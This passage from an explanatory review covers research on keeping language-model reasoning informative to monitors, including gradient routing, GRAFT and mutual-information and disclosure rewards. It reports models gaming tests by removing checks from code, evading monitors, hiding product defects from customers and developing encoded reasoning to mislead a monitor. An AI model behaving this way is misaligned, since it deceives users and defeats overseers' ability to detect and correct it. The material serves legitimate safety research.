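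Computing a gradient for each task slowed their training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that extra time to train a deeper network instead improved the whole trade-off. The overhead depends on the network and the number of objectives. In Kurin and colleagues' experiments, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum with 40 tasks, but only 30 percent slower on a street-scene dataset with few tasks.

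Kurin and colleagues also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the loss weights at each step. Applying it to correctness and an output penalty therefore amounts to adjusting $\lambda$ during training. When preserving the reasoning is an objective, the adjusted weight is the toy model's 0.447. By the tenth step, the weight needed has fallen to 0.21, so keeping it fixed at 0.447 would eventually make the word more common in the reasoning than at the start.

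The multi-task results suggest that a developer who wants a reasonable compromise might do as well by tuning one fixed weight. They are weaker evidence about how to keep the reasoning constant, because the studies compared how well networks performed their tasks. An automatically adjusted weight is more useful when the goal is to keep one quantity constant.

### Routing gradients to chosen weights

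In gradient routing, researchers choose in advance which parts of a network each piece of data can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by multiplying gradients by masks that depend on the data, where 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it. The masks don't affect the forward computation, so the network still uses all its parts to make a prediction.

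Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights. Wherever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one entry of the model's internal state in layers 6 to 18. That entry also came to represent related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the gradients for those words were not restricted. They call this effect absorption. In other experiments, with models of up to 700 million weights, they routed unwanted knowledge to extra neurons and then deleted those neurons.

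Routing the toy model's penalty to $b$ gives the same update as projecting each weight separately, $(0, 0, -0.223)$, with no spillover. But an ordinary network has no obvious equivalent of $b$. Routing limits which weights the penalty changes, but reasoning tokens can still use those weights. If the chosen neurons are also active during the reasoning, changing them will change the reasoning. To prevent this, the developer has to reserve some weights for answers, as a switched adapter does.

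A mixture-of-experts model might make it easier to reserve parameters for answers, because each token already uses only some of the model's sub-networks, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Of the experts, hazardous text updates only these, and general text can't use them. A developer could similarly reserve some experts for answers and apply the penalty only to those. But in that paper, both kinds of text also update the routing component, through which the penalty could still affect the reasoning.

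In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing in a way that can make the penalty unnecessary. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small adapters to a frozen language model, one permanent and one removable. If a monitor flags a response as cheating, the response updates only the removable adapter. Other responses update both. After training, they delete the removable adapter. They also trained the permanent adapter on its own in a separate environment that didn't allow cheating.

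Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles for which the model returned both a solution and the code that checked it. The monitor recognized only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalized flagged responses, the model stopped using that method but removed a check from the code in about 26 percent of responses. With GRAFT, cheating fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where it couldn't cheat, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both adapters learned from every response, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of cases after one adapter was deleted.

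In this experiment, the monitor determined which weights changed but did not affect the reward, so there was no penalty to spill over into the reasoning. Another experiment, with a much smaller model, resembles the one in which "the answer" replaced "ground truth". The reward favoured certain emphatic words, and the monitor flagged "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". When flagged responses were penalised, the model consistently used "indeed".

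Models trained with GRAFT often perform worse on the intended task than models trained with a reward penalty. Useful skills can end up in the adapter that the researchers delete, and if the model cheats in every response, training has no honest attempts to reinforce. GRAFT also fails if what the adapter learns from flagged cheating doesn't generalize to cheating that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues' main results concern cheating and task success, so they don't show whether the reasoning stays informative.

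Evidence from other uses of gradient masking is mixed. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) routed repeated text to one set of neurons and other text to another. The model performed worse than a standard one even before the researchers removed any neurons, and removing them did further damage as training went on. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used Cloud and colleagues' original method to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, and found that it made training much less efficient. The model finished training with about the same loss that a model trained on imperfectly filtered data reached after 20 percent of its training. A newer version of the method, which masks gradients differently, gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge.

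## Training the reasoning to stay informative

Projecting a penalty away from the reasoning amounts to rewarding one property that the developer has named. Three papers from 2026 present methods that reward reasoning more broadly, for helping to predict the answer or for disclosing what influenced it. These methods score the reasoning itself and don't try to stop the answer's reward from reaching it. Yan and Hewitt's description training has a similar aim but relies on the ordinary reward for the answer.

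### How well the reasoning predicts the answer

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the chain of thought and the answer. This mutual information is zero if the reasoning doesn't help predict the answer beyond what the question already provides. The paper turns it into a training reward that requires no monitor and no labelled examples of misbehaviour.

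The estimate uses the group of responses that GRPO samples for each question anyway. For response $i$ in a group of $K$, it is

$$\hat I_i = \log p_\theta(o_i \mid c_i, q) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(o_i \mid c_k, q).$$

The first term measures how likely the answer is after its own reasoning, and the second measures how likely it is on average across all the chains of thought in the group. Suppose an answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the estimate is $\log(0.8/0.275)$, or about 1.07. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the estimate would be zero. The researchers divide the estimate by the answer's length, rescale it, cap it and add it to the other rewards.

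A monitor usually looks for one property of the answer, such as whether a program cheats its tests. If $Y$ is that property, the mutual information splits into two parts:

$$I(O; C \mid Q) = I(Y; C \mid Q) + I(O; C \mid Y, Q).$$

Only the first part, $I(Y;C\mid Q)$, helps the monitor. Anwar and colleagues proved that reading the reasoning can improve the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;C\mid Q)}$, compared with reading only the question. If the first part is 0.02, for example, the improvement is at most 20 percentage points. But training can raise the total by increasing only the second part. A model might start listing its variable names in advance, which makes its program easier to predict but doesn't help the monitor tell whether the program cheats.

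### Less cheating or more visible cheating

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks that a model could cheat on. In coding, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see, while a third was hidden. In mathematics, the checker accepted any negative number, and the prompt hinted at this. In formalization, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and earned the reward for any translation that compiled, even a meaningless one. In some runs, a second reward favoured reasoning that a monitor didn't flag as cheating. The table shows the final results, in percent, for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights.

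| Task | Rewards | Cheating | Genuine success | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy if nothing were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task | 96 | 3 | 92 | 4 |
| Coding | Task, monitor | 72 | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Coding | Task, monitor, mutual information | 12 | 71 | 89 | 88 |
| Mathematics | Task | 99 | 1 | 32 | 1 |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor | 97 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor, mutual information | 1 | 19 | 94 | 99 |
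| Formalization | Task | 85 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Formalization | Task, monitor | 98 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Formalization | Task, monitor, mutual information | 26 | 23 | 51 | 74 |

Adding the mutual-information reward greatly reduced cheating on every task. The monitor's accuracy also rose, but this is weak evidence that the reasoning exposed the remaining cheating, because even a monitor that never flags anything becomes more accurate as cheating falls. The last column shows this baseline accuracy, which equals the share of responses that didn't cheat. With the mutual-information reward, the monitor was about as accurate as this baseline on coding, slightly less accurate on mathematics and much less accurate on formalization.

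The drop in cheating makes sense given the two rewards together. The monitor's reward discourages reasoning in which the model admits to cheating, and the mutual information reward discourages reasoning that doesn't match the answer. Anwar and colleagues point out that in coding, an honest solution with an honest explanation satisfies both.

There is better evidence that the reasoning became more informative. A judge scored how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer, from 0 to 4. Compared with the task reward alone, the score rose from 0.8 to 2.6 on coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 on formalization. On mathematics it rose from 2.1 to 3.3, but the monitor's reward without mutual information raised it just as much.

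### Repairing models whose reasoning had degraded

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) made mutual information the goal of a separate training stage with no task reward. They capped the reward at each group's 75th percentile so that training would concentrate on the less informative chains of thought.

They also added a penalty, because a model could raise mutual information by developing a private code in which an innocent-looking phrase in the reasoning signals a particular answer. The penalty limits how far the probabilities of answers, given the same chain of thought, can move from those of the starting model. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the relative change in each answer's probability. A controller adjusts the penalty's weight to keep the divergence near a fixed target.

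The training uses a form of credit masking that applies the mutual-information gradient only to reasoning tokens and the penalty's gradient only to answer tokens. Because the weights are shared, updates to the reasoning can also change how the model answers after a given chain of thought. The penalty counteracts this parametric spillover, which runs from reasoning to answers instead of from answers to reasoning.

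The model can still change which chains of thought it writes, and this can make it easier to monitor in two ways. It can keep misbehaving but reveal it in its reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or it can switch to reasoning that leads to better behaviour, which they call replacement.

They repaired three kinds of degraded model. The first was a Qwen2.5 model that had learned to cheat on the coding task while evading a monitor. The table shows the results, all in percent except length. "Cheats caught" is the share of cheating programs that a monitor flagged from the reasoning alone.

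| Repair training | Reasoning length (tokens) | Cheating | Correct programs | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Mutual information and penalty | 237 | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Mutual information only | 359 | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 233 | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

With both parts of the method, undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of responses to about 17 percent. The drop came mostly from a change in the reasoning the model wrote, since the training barely changed how it turned reasoning into code. When the unrepaired model continued from the repaired model's reasoning, it wrote correct programs 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.0 percent after its own reasoning. The repaired model wrote correct programs 48.2 percent of the time.

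The second model, gpt-oss-120b, had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor and the threat of shutdown, but they contained no examples of disguised reasoning. After repair, explicit denials of a defect fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent of cases, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5 to 93.1 percent.

The third model was another copy of gpt-oss-120b, which had learned to keep its reasoning short. On difficult science questions, repair recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the lost monitorability.

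None of these models had degraded because of an output penalty. The method might also work less well on a model whose behaviour never varies, because mutual information depends on differences between responses to the same question. If half the responses cheat, knowing which ones do gives one bit of information. If 99 percent cheat, it gives 0.08 bits, and if all of them cheat, it gives none. Yan and Hewitt's models exceeded the word limit every time, so a mutual-information reward would not have favoured reasoning that mentioned they would exceed it.

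### Whether longer reasoning explains the gains

The coding results count against the explanation that a reward improves monitorability just by making the model write more, which leaves more room for useful information. The model rewarded for length wrote almost as much as the repaired one, yet the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of its cheats. When Anwar and colleagues compared only chains of thought of 61 to 150 tokens, the monitor caught 2.1 percent of the cheats before repair and 32.0 percent after.

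On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the reasoning became more informative while its average length fell from 482 to 429 tokens. A monitor read the beginning of the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be unsafe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent. A reward for length lowered it to 58.6 percent. The length reward did about as well as mutual information only for the model with shortened reasoning, so extra length may explain much of that model's repair.

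A model could also make its answer predictable by copying it into the reasoning. About 35 percent of the repaired coding model's chains of thought contained such copies. Deleting the copies lowered the share of cheats caught only slightly, from 37.4 to 35.6 percent.

### Rewarding a model for disclosing an influence

A high mutual-information score may be unrelated to the property a developer cares about. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) target a narrower kind of information, which is whether the reasoning reveals that an addition to the prompt influenced the answer. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts, one with and one without an addition such as a suggested answer, extra evidence, or pressure to underperform or deceive.

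During reinforcement learning, a frozen language model judges each response in two separate calls. In one it sees only the answer and decides whether the answer does what the addition encourages. In the other it sees only the reasoning and decides whether the reasoning cites the addition as a reason and commits to that outcome. The reward depends on both judgements:

| | Reasoning discloses the influence | Reasoning does not |
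|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the addition | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not follow it | −2 | 0 |

GRPO then applies this reward to both the reasoning and the answer, so it can encourage the model to follow the addition as well as to disclose doing so. If the judge recognizes the disclosure more than a third of the time, a response that follows the addition gets a higher reward on average than one that ignores it. For prompts that encourage deception, an openly explained deception gets the highest reward. A developer using this reward would need to check that the model hadn't become more willing to deceive.

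Fu and colleagues also trained models by imitation. They instructed a copy of the model to explain how the addition affected its decision, including when it had rejected or ignored the addition. The student model then learned from these explanations without seeing the instructions. In a third method, the student wrote its own reasoning and the instructed copy supplied a target for each token. Neither of these methods rewards the model for following the addition.

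To evaluate the results, Fu and colleagues addressed a weakness in Guan and colleagues' score for this kind of test. In the earlier example of a hint to choose D, a monitor that flagged 71 percent of the D answers counted as fully sensitive. They proved that this 100 percent sensitivity is only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches. The lower bound in this example is 58 percent. They report a separate score for each bound.

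The tests covered three models, each with three monitors that had not served as the judge during training. The score based on the upper bound rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. With reinforcement learning, the lower-bound score rose by an average of 15.7 points out of 100 for Mistral Small 3.2, but by only 2.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Imitating the screened explanations raised it by 8.4 points for Mistral and 4.8 for Qwen, though the methods had different training budgets.

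One test prompt asked how to market a privacy app that secretly collects data, and added that downloads might suffer if the description didn't emphasize privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its reasoning that it must refuse to deceive users for the sake of downloads, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After training with any of the three methods, it still promoted the app's privacy, but wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so because of the pressure for downloads.

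### The dispute over rewarding reasoning

All these methods put direct pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic generally try to avoid. The main worry is that a model will learn to score well without becoming more transparent, as OpenAI's agents did when they were heavily optimized against a monitor. A reward for informative reasoning could fail in the same way, and the high scores would then give developers false confidence.

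*Monitorability Is Trainable* replies that reasoning is always under pressure, because ordinary training shapes it to produce rewarded answers and does nothing to preserve details that only a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising only the outputs obscured the reasoning, even on tasks outside the training set.

The earlier mutual-information experiments partly support this reply. When the task reward was used alone, it did not score the reasoning, yet the monitor still missed about two thirds of the cheating in mathematics and at least four fifths in formalization. Those rewards were faulty, however, and Xiong and colleagues found that training with accurate correctness rewards often makes reasoning more informative, at least at first. The case for adding a second objective is therefore stronger when a reward is faulty or penalizes wording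 than when it accurately measures success.

The objection applies more strongly to some rewards than to others. Fu and colleagues' reward depends on one judge's verdicts, so a model could learn that judge's weaknesses. The improvement with three other monitors suggests that this didn't happen much. However, Fu and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models could still conceal an influence when instructed to, or evade a monitor they knew about.

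A mutual-information reward gives the model no particular monitor to fool, but it can encourage a code that only the model can read, because the estimate uses the model's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. Of five runs with the mutual-information reward, one produced clear reasoning, and three partly misled the monitor, for example with mistakes that looked deliberate and that the model ignored in its answer. The fifth produced heavily encoded reasoning with by far the highest mutual information, but then failed at the equations. Estimating the probabilities with a different model would remove the reward for codes that only the trained model can read, but might make the estimate less reliable.

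The penalty in the later method should discourage such codes, but its experiments didn't include the equation task. They did test whether repair made the model with shortened reasoning better at following instructions that restrict its chain of thought, an ability that could help it hide information. Its length-adjusted compliance rate was 6.1 percent before repair and 6.0 or 7.0 percent after, depending on the penalty's budget. It is not yet known how well the gains would last under further training or deliberate evasion.

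In another test in the earlier paper, researchers told gpt-oss-120b in the prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4 to 55 percent. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the scoring in only about 1 percent of responses, and the reasoning remained easy to follow. Still, a model that works out the reward for itself might repeat the answer in the same way.
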